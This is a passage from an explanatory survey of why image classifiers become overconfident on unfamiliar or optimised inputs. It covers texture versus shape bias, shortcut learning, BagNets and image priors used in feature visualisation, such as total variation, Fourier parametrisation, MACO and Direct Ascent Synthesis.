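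Other kinds of input have no upper limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to networks in which only some inputs grow. A model that predicts the course of the disease from a brain scan and the time elapsed can become overconfident as the elapsed time increases, even if the scan stays the same.

The theorem also doesn't identify which class gets the highest confidence, because that depends on the direction. It therefore can't explain why a search succeeds for nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

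The theorem also does not cover every modern architecture. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded by rescaling a network's internal features. Vision transformers use layer normalisation, yet static easily fooled ViT-B/16. Bounded logits can still be far enough apart to produce near-certainty, so a network can be easy to fool even if its logits do not grow without limit, as they do in the theorem.

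### Confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images

Classifiers are not certain about everything unfamiliar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on inputs that differed from their training data, such as corrupted photographs and sketches of ImageNet objects. As the inputs became less familiar, the predictions tended to move towards the frequencies of the labels in the training set, which is what a network would predict if it had to ignore the input.

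Kang and colleagues traced this to the size of the internal features. The weights in later layers respond strongly to the combinations of features found in training images. Unfamiliar images match these combinations less well, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's built-in constants, which approximated the label frequencies, dominate the output. They do not claim that this always happens, and they found an exception in adversarial inputs.

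*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) likewise finds that softmax confidence is unreliable far from the data in simple, low-dimensional problems but works moderately well in deeper networks. It scored between 75% and 99% across datasets and architectures when used to detect unfamiliar inputs.

A classifier can be much less confident on typical noise than on real images and still be easy to fool, because a search for fooling images looks for inputs that produce a strong signal instead of sampling at random. Hein and colleagues found that an MNIST network had an average confidence of 46.3% on smoothed noise, compared with 99.1% on real digits. When they altered the same kind of noise to raise the confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose to 100%.

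### Forced choice and the missing "none of these"

Softmax contributes to the problem by dividing all the probability among the known classes, even when an image belongs to none of them. In the noise experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, replacing softmax with separate yes-or-no outputs cut the error rate from 98.35% to 68%. Softmax therefore explained part of the false confidence, but most of the errors remained. Even without competition between classes, a linear score can be high for inputs far from the training data.

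An obvious remedy is to add an "other" class. In the two-class example, suppose that 1% of values come from a third class with a much wider distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The best classifier gives this class a probability of 0.2% at $x=1$, 84% at $x=5$ and almost 100% at $x=10$. It is no longer falsely certain about extreme values, and its predictions for ordinary ones barely change.

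The remedy works here because the classifier is given the exact distribution of "other" values. An image classifier has to learn the "other" class from examples, and nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't a known object. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of classifiers for plant diseases, calls it a "strong but operationally demanding assumption" that the unfamiliar images are known and labelled during training. The MNIST networks retrained on fooling images had this problem, since evolution kept producing new images outside the added class.

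The theorem still applies when a classifier has an ordinary "other" class, because that class's logit is also linear in each outer region and may be lower than another class's. Rashid and colleagues tested this on inputs scaled up 10,000 times. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of real test images and measured the share of the scaled inputs that also passed. With an "other" class, 99.9% of inputs in random directions passed on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 results varied greatly between training runs.

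They computed the extra logit from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights. A square eventually outgrows any linear function, so the extra class has the largest logit far from the data. None of the far-away inputs passed. On more realistic unfamiliar images, however, the squared version did no better than the ordinary "other" class. With CIFAR-10 networks, 6.0% of these images passed with the squared version, 5.7% with the ordinary one and 51.1% with a standard classifier. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, both versions let through more than a quarter. The guarantee applies to inputs infinitely far from the data, so it seems to help little with images, whose range of brightness is limited.

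### Training for low confidence

Instead of adding a class, developers can train a network to give all its existing classes equal probability on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) does this with a large set of unrelated images, and the resulting networks were also much better at detecting kinds of images that were not in that set. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that this training often lowers accuracy on the original task. *AOE* (2026) shows mathematically that training towards equal probabilities shrinks the differences between logits, an effect it calls over-softening.

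Hein and colleagues used noise instead of unrelated images. They trained one set of networks on smoothed noise and another on noise that they altered slightly during training to make the network as confident as they could. The table gives their CIFAR-10 networks' average confidence, which cannot fall below 10%.

| Input | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
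| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Training on plain noise solved the problem for plain noise, but for almost no inputs found by a search. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues' network learned to reject all of their random noise but still failed after one gradient step. Worst-case training did much better without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it made no difference to photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the training images far more than noise does. The altered noise stayed within 0.3 of its starting point, so these results don't show how the networks would perform against a search that can change an image without limit.

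### Extrapolation and partial features

Nguyen and colleagues combined two ideas in their explanation, that a classifier's confidence extends well beyond its data and that the classifier learns only some features of an object. A classifier can have either problem without the other.

The classifier with the logit $2x$ uses the only feature there is perfectly, but it is still almost certain at $x=10$. In the opposite case, a jaguar classifier sits behind a perfect filter that lets through only real photographs. Its confidence can't extend beyond photographs, but it may still recognise jaguars by their spots alone, and would then label a photograph of a jaguar-print sofa "jaguar".

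Repeated elements in an image that fools a classifier do not by themselves show that the network has failed to learn global structure. If the fox logit rises roughly in proportion to the evidence, a second pair of ears may raise it even in a network that has learned where a fox's ears, body and legs belong. The extra ears take the image beyond anything in the training set, so the higher logit could come from extrapolation, a failure to learn global structure, or both. Testing for that failure alone requires images close to ordinary photographs, with only the arrangement of the object's parts or its texture changed.

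## Which features classifiers learn: spots, texture and whole objects

The jaguar argument reported by Yosinski and colleagues assumes that training a network to tell classes apart does not teach it features the classes share, such as four legs. A small calculation shows when this assumption holds.

### Jaguars, lions and sofas

Suppose a classifier has to tell jaguars from lions, which are equally common, and can detect only two features. Spots are visible in 95% of jaguar images and 2% of lion images, and legs are visible in 99% of both. Within each class, the two features occur independently. For an image with spots and legs, Bayes' rule gives "jaguar" a probability of

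$$\frac{0.95\times 0.99}{0.95\times 0.99+0.02\times 0.99}=0.979$$

If the legs disappear, each 0.99 becomes 0.01. The two factors still cancel, so the probability stays at 0.979, although such an image is 99 times rarer. The classifier's answer is correct for the question it was trained on. Drawing legs therefore doesn't help a search that maximises this probability.

We can add a third class, leopard-print sofas, which are as common as the two animals. Spots are visible in 95% of the sofa images, and animal legs in 1%.

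| Image | P(jaguar), with lions as the only rivals | P(jaguar), with lions and sofas as rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Spots and legs | 0.979 | 0.970 |
| Spots, no legs | 0.979 | 0.010 |

Legs, which did not help in the previous case, are now needed to tell jaguars from spotted sofas. A classifier that ignored them would label only 64% of images correctly, compared with 97% for one that used both features.

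The rival classes also have to be common enough to affect accuracy noticeably. If sofas make up only 1% of the images and the two animals share the rest equally, ignoring the legs lowers accuracy from 96.0% to 95.5%. Training would do little to make the classifier learn about legs, even though they are still the best way to recognise a sofa.

Whether a classifier learns an animal's structure depends on the other classes. In the ImageNet experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, 130 of the 1,000 classes were dogs and cats. Having four legs doesn't help a classifier tell these animals from one another, and it can tell them from teapots by their fur as well as by their legs.

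### Shortcuts

A classifier that can tell an animal from a teapot by its spots does not also need its fur and legs, and real networks often fail to learn such redundant features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images drawn from the same source as the training images but fails under other conditions. For example, a network may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then fail to recognise a cow at the beach.

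Researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used the objects' shape, their position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, but it learned position. It did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects appeared elsewhere.

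Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise, contributes to this reliance on spots. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is that probability minus one, so the gradient's size falls from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.01 at 99%. Once spots alone have brought most jaguar photographs to 99%, the gradient available for learning other features from those photographs is about a fiftieth of what it was at 50%.

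A classifier may therefore ignore a jaguar's legs for two reasons. The legs may carry no information about the label, as with the lions, or the network may already get the same information more easily from another feature. More photographs of the same kind would not solve either problem, but changing the classes it must distinguish from jaguars could.

### Classifying without any layout

How much of ImageNet can a network solve without knowing where an object's parts belong? Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that cannot represent this. Their BagNets are variants of ResNet-50 that see an image only through small square patches:

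1. The network computes features for each patch separately.
2. A linear classifier turns these features into a score for every class.
3. The network averages the scores over all patches to obtain the logits.
4. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Rearranging the patches would not change the result. Even so, with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, each about 0.6% of the image area, the network's top five labels included the correct one for 80.5% of test images, similar to AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 87.6%.

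Because the patch scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most. Text identified book jackets, and the transition from suit to neck identified grooms. For the tench, a large fish, the most important patches often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Fingers are a good discriminative cue for the tench class even though they aren't part of the fish.

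BagNets show that classifying ImageNet images does not require much knowledge of layout, but an ordinary network might still learn it. To find out, the researchers tested VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on "texturised" images, which have roughly the same local features as the originals but in a scrambled arrangement. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. The scrambling algorithm doesn't work with ResNets, so this result covers only one family of networks.

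Another test compared the effect of masking several patches at once with the sum of the effects of masking each alone. If a network only adds up local evidence, the two should be equal. For VGG-16, they were nearly equal when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks the patches interacted more, so those networks must combine information over longer distances.

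### Cats with elephant skin

The best-known test of what networks rely on sets an object's shape against its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the textures of another, to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four convolutional networks. They told the human participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

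The researchers then calculated shape bias, which is the share of answers matching the shape among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks' answers matched the texture more often than the shape, though the margin was smallest for AlexNet, the subject of most of the early fooling experiments.

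To test whether the training images caused networks to rely on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, creating Stylized-ImageNet, in which texture no longer indicates the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. The table shows how often the correct label was among the top five predictions for networks trained and tested on the same collection. The BagNet scores on ordinary ImageNet are slightly below or equal to those in the earlier experiments.

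| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Without informative textures, small patches are no longer enough to classify an image. ResNet-50 lost far less accuracy than the BagNets, so it must have learned to combine information across larger parts of the image. As in the sofa example, but on a larger scale, the same architecture learns different features when different features separate the classes. The result also shows that a discriminative network can learn shape.

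In this experiment, Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, and for man-made objects they often used pictures of many copies of the object. A picture of many bottles therefore counts as a texture, even though a network has to respond to the outline of a bottle to recognise it. This matters for fooling images, because an image filled with fox ears would also count as a texture.

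### Removing one cue at a time

A network that classifies by texture when shape and texture conflict may still depend on shape for ordinary photographs. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore removed each cue separately in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They also criticised the earlier images, in which the texture included colours and pieces of outline and covered the background as well as the object. People had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

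The new experiment used 800 photographs from 16 categories. The researchers cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall arrangement. They used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shapes too, and weakened the texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same person's or network's accuracy on the original photographs.

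| Viewer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The basic ResNet-50's accuracy fell most under the 6-by-6 shuffle, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape. The pieces in this grid are about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches of the largest BagNet. If ResNet-50 only counted features of that size, shuffling should have had little effect on its accuracy, apart from the effect of the false edges where the pieces meet. Its accuracy fell by almost three quarters, so it probably uses relations over longer distances.

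The 3-by-3 shuffle is more relevant to the question of the missing legs, because it can leave a head or a paw intact but move it to the wrong place. Networks still classified these images well, but so did people, who know where a jaguar's head belongs. High accuracy on shuffled images therefore shows that a viewer can classify an image without the correct layout, but the viewer may still have learned that layout.

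The comparison between shape and texture has a different weakness, in that a network could lose more accuracy from the 6-by-6 shuffle than from the smoothing filter simply because the shuffle did more damage. In a check at almost the same setting, the shuffle left only about a fifth of the measured shape, while the filter left about half of the measured texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculated $J$, the variation between categories divided by the variation within them. The damage done by an alteration is then

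$$\text{damage}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

This allows a comparison between a blur that weakens texture and a distortion that disrupts shape when both make the categories equally hard to separate. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks retained less accuracy after blurring than after distortion, so texture again mattered more than shape on this measure.

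However, Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations, replacing the shuffle with a smooth warp and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. At one pair of settings, before any matching for damage, the convolutional networks retained less accuracy after the blur (68.3%) than after the warp (72.3%). The new alterations may therefore account for part of the reversal. Blurring also erases fine outlines, and one of the study's measures of shape fell to 57% of its original value.

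Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found problems with the conflicting images and with the way researchers score them. People often disagreed when naming the textures in these images. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, choosing among all their classes, gave the shape's label only 4% of the time and the texture's label 21% of the time. A shape bias calculated from such answers ignores the roughly three quarters that matched neither cue. It is also the same, 80%, for a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as for one that recognises 80% and 20%.

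Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate images, using ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score depends on how high the correct label ranks among all the classes. For a standard ResNet-50, texture's share of the combined score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflicting images. Among differently trained versions of ResNet-50, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to recognise both cues better. But a network that recognises clocks by shape and strawberries by texture could still recognise jaguars by their spots alone, so an even overall score is little evidence of how it recognises any particular animal.

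"Texture bias" is thus too simple a description, and the size of the bias depends heavily on the test. The evidence better supports the claim that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet get much of their accuracy from local features, whether patches of fur or pieces of outline. A network that classifies an image by its texture may still retain information about shape. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work that found such information in the intermediate layers of networks whose final answers did not follow shape.

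### Larger vision models and language models

Models trained on much larger collections tend to rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which is trained only on images. CLIP's results in the shuffling experiment were very close to people's. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions favours the meaning of an image over its surface detail.

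Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, usually receive the image through an encoder such as CLIP. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed these models the conflicting images with a list of the 16 categories and asked which fitted best. The models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, and one widely used version of CLIP scored about 60% on the same images.

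Gavrikov and colleagues varied the shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt, without much effect on accuracy. The encoder must therefore have passed on both shape and texture, and the rest of the system determined which one the answer was based on. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact percentages don't describe current systems. The problems with the conflicting images also affect these percentages. At the time, the only known models to match people's shape bias were classifiers built from image generators.

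A classifier with a strong shape bias hasn't necessarily learned the shape of the whole animal. In the conflicting images, a cat's ears and face may be enough to identify the shape as a cat. These tests don't measure whether a classifier would also accept a cat with three heads.

### How local features become repeated parts

The way a network uses local features explains why optimised images so often contain many copies of one part. BagNets provide the simplest case. If an image has $N$ patches and $e_c(x_i)$ is the evidence for class $c$ in patch $x_i$, the logit is

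$$l_c(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_c(x_i)$$

If we ignore the overlap between patches, the gradient for a patch's pixels depends only on that patch. Each patch therefore changes towards whatever gives the most evidence for the class, regardless of its neighbours.

Brendel and Bethge point out that such a model would score five loose wheels higher as a "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. Suppose an image has 100 patches, the logit is the average evidence per patch, and a wheel contributes 10 points, a piece of the frame 2 and an empty patch none. A bicycle with two wheels and six patches of frame gets a logit of 0.32. Five wheels get 0.50, and a wheel in every patch gets 10. Gradient ascent can therefore keep raising the logit by adding wheels beyond the second, without ever drawing a frame.

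Ordinary convolutional networks share part of this structure. They apply the same filters at every position, so a detector that works in one corner works everywhere. Yosinski and colleagues examined one such detector in the fifth layer of their network, where each detector produces a 13-by-13 map of responses. It responded to human and animal faces despite changes in their size, pose and surroundings. This flexibility is useful for classifying photographs, where a face can be almost anywhere, but it also means that a face can begin to form in many places at once when a search starts from noise.

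Yosinski and colleagues also noted that the gradient is rarely zero at any pixel. Even when part of the image already shows the object, optimization keeps changing pixels elsewhere to increase the activation slightly. The results include what they call "copies of common motifs without global structure".

In the fooling experiments, removing copies of a repeated pattern often lowered the networks' confidence, so the networks evidently used more than the single strongest response in the image. Their final layers have separate weights for each position in the map, so they could in principle respond to a head above a body and limit the effect of repetition. But photographs show animals in so many positions and sizes that no single arrangement on the map is reliable, which should push training towards tolerating varied arrangements in these layers too.

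Even a network that has learned something about how parts are arranged can produce a sheet of repeated parts, because small changes to noise more easily create another patch of rosettes than a correctly assembled jaguar.

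## Hand-designed image priors

Yosinski and colleagues proposed that earlier searches had failed to produce images of whole objects because their image priors were too weak. If so, the classifier's parameters may encode a jaguar's four legs to some extent, as well as its spots, but gradient ascent finds easier ways to raise the score.

As evidence, Yosinski and colleagues point to beetles they drew with somewhat better priors. The beetles have structure spanning more than 100 pixels in an image 227 pixels wide. The priors only shrank, blurred or erased pixels and contained no information about beetles, so the arrangement of distant parts must have come from the classifier.

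This is good evidence that the classifier had learned more than small patches of texture, but it doesn't settle the question of the legs. The researchers chose these pictures because they were interpretable. The beetles may also reflect a single large feature instead of an arrangement of parts. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) reports that a unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer already covers a region of the image 163 pixels wide.

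Testing the hypothesis properly requires stronger priors. Nobody can write down $p(x)$ for photographs, so researchers designed simple substitutes, each meant to counter a particular way optimised images look wrong.

### Why gradients favour fine detail

Any image can be described as a sum of waves. Long waves, or low frequencies, make up its broad areas of light and dark, while short waves, or high frequencies, make up its grain and sharp edges. In photographs, most of the energy is in the low frequencies. Images from an unconstrained search contain far too much high-frequency energy.

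Yosinski and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on the edge filters in a network's first layer. Across ImageNet's validation photographs and four separately trained networks, the five lowest-frequency filters had a mean activation of 90, and the five highest-frequency filters had a mean of 5.4. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds probably needs larger weights for the high-frequency filters, or their signals would hardly count. For example, a low-frequency filter with a weight of 0.1 and a high-frequency filter with a weight of about 1.7 would each contribute about 9 to the unit's input.

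Backpropagation to the image multiplies the gradient by these same weights, so the high-frequency filter receives a gradient about 17 times larger, and each step adds too much fine detail. This explanation assumes that a filter's average activation represents its usual behaviour, and Yosinski and colleagues say the explanation needs more study.

### Shrinking, blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues alternated gradient steps with a small correction, which they wrote as an operator $r$:

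$$x\leftarrow r\!\left(x+\eta\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)$$

Here $a$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $\eta$ the step size. They tried four corrections.

*L2 decay* multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below one. Large values lose the most, so a few extreme pixels can't dominate the image. Decay does little against static because the corresponding penalty depends only on the sizes of the pixel values. Shuffling all the pixels of a photograph would leave the penalty unchanged. If the decay is too strong, the optimisation fails. At 30% per step, existing pixel values shrink to 8% of their size after seven steps unless gradient updates keep restoring them.

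*Gaussian blur* replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. A blur with a standard deviation of one pixel removes about 99% of a pattern that repeats every two pixels, but only about 5% of one that repeats every 20. Small blurs accumulate, so the researchers saved computation by blurring only every few steps. Too much blurring also removes edges that belong to the object. In the earlier fooling experiments, heavier blurring kept many classes below 99% confidence.

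*Clipping pixels with small norm* sets the faintest pixels to zero, the value of the average image. This counters gradient ascent's tendency to fill the background with patterns that raise the activation only slightly. *Clipping pixels with small contribution* erases the pixels that matter least to the unit. Measuring each pixel's contribution exactly would take a separate run of the network for each of the 51,529 pixels, so Yosinski and colleagues approximated it by multiplying the pixel's values by their gradients, summing over the three colours and taking the absolute value. Applying either kind of clipping too strongly made the images harder to interpret. Neither directly prevents repetition, since the pixels in several copies of a part can all have large enough norms and contributions to survive.

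The corrections worked better together than alone. To find good combinations, the researchers generated images with 300 random settings, looked through the results and chose four settings that complemented one another.

| L2 decay per step | Blur width, every four steps | Faintest pixels erased | Least important pixels erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 50% | none |
| 30% | none | 20% | none |
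| 0.01% | 1.0 | none | none |
| none | 0.5 | none | 90% |

The first setting tended to show a few important regions, the second fine detail and the third broader patterns. Yosinski and colleagues considered the third the best single choice. It has no clipping and hardly any decay, so most of its effect must have come from mild blurring. They chose the settings by eye, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the priors and how much from the selection.

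### Total variation

Another way to suppress fine detail is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used a penalty called total variation:

$$R(x)=\sum_{i,j}\left((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right)^{\beta/2}$$

The exponent $\beta$ determines how strongly the penalty discourages sharp edges. Suppose brightness rises by 10 units along a row of pixels. With $\beta=1$, the penalty is 10 whether the rise is a single jump of 10 or ten steps of 1. With $\beta=2$, the penalty is 100 for the jump but still 10 for the ten steps, so minimizing it leads to more gradual transitions.

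With $\beta=1$, isolated spikes appeared in the images. Convolutional networks subsample their input, and the spikes formed at the sampled locations because the prior penalizes a sharp change least when it is confined to a spot with a short boundary. With $\beta=2$, the spikes disappeared but the image looked washed out. Values below 1 match the statistics of real photographs better, but they made the spikes worse. A prior can evidently be more accurate about one property of photographs and still produce a worse picture, because the search can introduce unrealistic features that the prior doesn't rule out.

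Mahendran and Vedaldi also discouraged extreme pixel values by penalizing their sixth power instead of their square. This penalty has little effect on ordinary contrast but rises steeply beyond it. In their later work, they added a firm upper limit on brightness. The limit alone was not enough, since many pixels ended up at the maximum.

Total variation was already used in image processing when Mahendran and Vedaldi applied it, mainly to reconstruct photographs from a network's internal activations. They found that several layers retain "photographically accurate information", so a classifier doesn't immediately discard an image's layout. But the activations for a particular photograph contain information about where everything was, whereas activation maximisation starts from a label, so the arrangement of a jaguar's body has to come from the network's weights.

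### Random shifts and other transformations

Jitter shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each gradient step. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted the idea from researchers at Google and found that it produced larger and crisper structures, for example when they maximised AlexNet's "tree frog" unit.

AlexNet's first layer applies its filters only at every fourth pixel. A fine pattern can raise the score by aligning with that grid, but it loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel. Jitter shifts the image during optimization, so a pattern that raises the score in one position may lower it in the next, while a broad shape raises it in both. Researchers extended the approach to small rotations and changes of scale.

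Jitter changes the class term, although the literature usually lists it among the image priors. The search maximises the average score over many shifted copies of the image, which amounts to using a classifier that is harder to exploit. Jitter favours a photograph over static only if the classifier's response to the photograph is more stable under shifts.

### Searching among frequencies

The article *Feature Visualization* concluded that optimisation problems with standard solutions often limit the quality of these pictures. Its solution was to store the image as the strengths and positions of waves, instead of as pixels. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write this method as

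$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(w\odot z)$$

The search adjusts the numbers $z$, one for each frequency. The fixed weights $w$ amplify the low frequencies, and the inverse Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds up the waves to form an image. In plain gradient ascent, the weights apply twice, first in the gradient for $z$ and again when $z$ becomes an image. A frequency with ten times the weight of another therefore changes a hundred times as fast in the image for the same image gradient.

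This doesn't exclude any image. The search can still reach static, but it takes longer and may find broad shapes first. Methods that blur the gradient but not the image work similarly, since fine detail can still build up if it keeps appearing in the gradient.

The advantage disappears in newer networks. On VGG, the method needed about a dozen kinds of random transformation, and Fel and colleagues report that it fails on modern architectures no matter how many they add. On a vision transformer, it produced images with far more high-frequency energy than photographs, which they had not seen with older networks such as VGG. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives this reliance on tricks as one reason feature visualisation has not been used more widely.

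Fel and colleagues therefore fixed the strength of every wave. Their method, MACO, separates each frequency into a magnitude $r$, which is the wave's strength, and a phase $\varphi$, which determines where its crests fall:

$$x=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})$$

The method fixes the Fourier magnitude $r$ at its average over a collection of photographs such as ImageNet and searches only over the phase $\varphi$. This choice draws on psychological experiments in which people relied more on phase than on magnitude to recognize objects. The only transformations the method uses are added noise and random crops.

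Natural magnitudes with random phases produce a cloudy pattern without any objects, so any object in a MACO image must come from the classifier's influence on the phases. This makes the method a fairly clean test of what a classifier has learned.

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on a vision transformer and two other networks, and MACO did better on all three of their measures. One measure was whether other classifiers recognised the intended class. For images made with a version of ResNet, six other networks recognised it in 82% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier images, so the MACO images are much less specific to one network. They are still far from photographs, though. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, which is zero for a perfect match, was only 2% to 8% lower for MACO than for the Fourier method (231 compared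 with 250 in the best case).

The random transformations make the images more natural but lower the class score. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops, the average logit rose from about 5 to 8, and it reached nearly 12 when they removed the noise too. Each time, the images became less natural by both measures used in this comparison. The crops may also encourage repeated parts, because a crop covers about a quarter of the image on average, so an image scores best if nearly every part of it contains evidence for the class.

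Fixing the magnitudes can also hide what a network has learned. MACO can't produce a fine, regular grid, even if a classifier responds to one, because a grid concentrates its energy in a few frequencies. Fel and colleagues accept that images may need to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal such features.

### The balance with the class term

In the three-part update, total variation belongs in the first term, like L2 decay. The negative gradient of the penalty takes the place of $\nabla_x\log p(x)$. Blurring and clipping have no such simple formula, so Nguyen and colleagues write them as an operator on the current image:

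$$x_{t+1}=r(x_t)+\nabla_x\log p(y=c\mid x_t)$$

None of these searches adds noise as part of the sampling, so the third weight is zero. Runs from different starting images often converge on a few similar pictures.

How strong the prior has to be depends on whether the class term maximises the log-probability or a logit. The gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the classifier becomes certain, as it does in training, so at 99% confidence even a weak prior can outweigh the class term. A logit's gradient need not shrink, so the search can keep adding evidence for the class, and the prior has to counteract this throughout.

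Nguyen and colleagues recommend the log-probability because it follows from Bayes' rule, but the beetles and the MACO images both came from maximising logits. Adding the same function of the image to all 1,000 logits would leave every probability unchanged, so the training labels determine only the differences between logits. An image that maximises a logit may therefore include features that do not affect the classification.

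### From local statistics to whole objects

Most of these priors correct only local properties such as colour, contrast and smoothness. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a "bell pepper" image with several pieces of pepper scattered across it. A smoothness prior does not prevent this, because an image of scattered pieces can be as smooth as an image of a single pepper.

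Researchers have tried to produce more coherent objects by concentrating changes near the centre of the image, starting from an average of training photographs, or gradually enlarging the image while following gradients from several layers. These methods helped somewhat, but the first two make the resulting images weaker evidence about the classifier. Concentrating changes near the centre leaves less room for extra copies of the object, whether or not the classifier would have accepted them, and an average of photographs may already contain the object's rough outline.

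### Direct Ascent Synthesis

The most striking recent results without a trained generator come from Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*. They used CLIP, the model that compares images with text, and searched for images that match a description such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". The image is a sum of components at many resolutions:

$$x=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\sum_{r}\mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\right)$$

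The smallest component, $P_1$, is a single colour for the whole image, and the largest has 224 by 224 pixels. The program enlarges the components to full size and adds them, and the tanh function keeps the sum within the permitted brightness range. Each step of the search changes all the components together to increase the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text.

The gradient for $P_1$ combines the gradients of all 50,176 pixels. Fine patterns mostly cancel out in this sum, while broad changes in brightness add up, so the search makes large changes to broad shapes early on. As with the Fourier method, any image is still possible. The largest component could produce static by itself, but the search tends not to use it that way.

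Fort and Whitaker also shifted the image by up to 56 pixels, added noise and averaged the gradients of three CLIP models. A search took 100 steps and ran in a few seconds on one graphics processor. In their example, optimising the pixels directly produced a noise-like pattern. Using transformations and several models gave the pattern some structure, and also using the different resolutions produced a coherent picture.

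The multi-resolution prior contains no information about volcanoes or cities, so the content and much of the composition must come from CLIP. This is strong evidence that a model can learn large-scale structure without being trained to generate images. The pictures also have a frequency spectrum like that of photographs, but this is weaker evidence because the search favours low frequencies regardless of the model.

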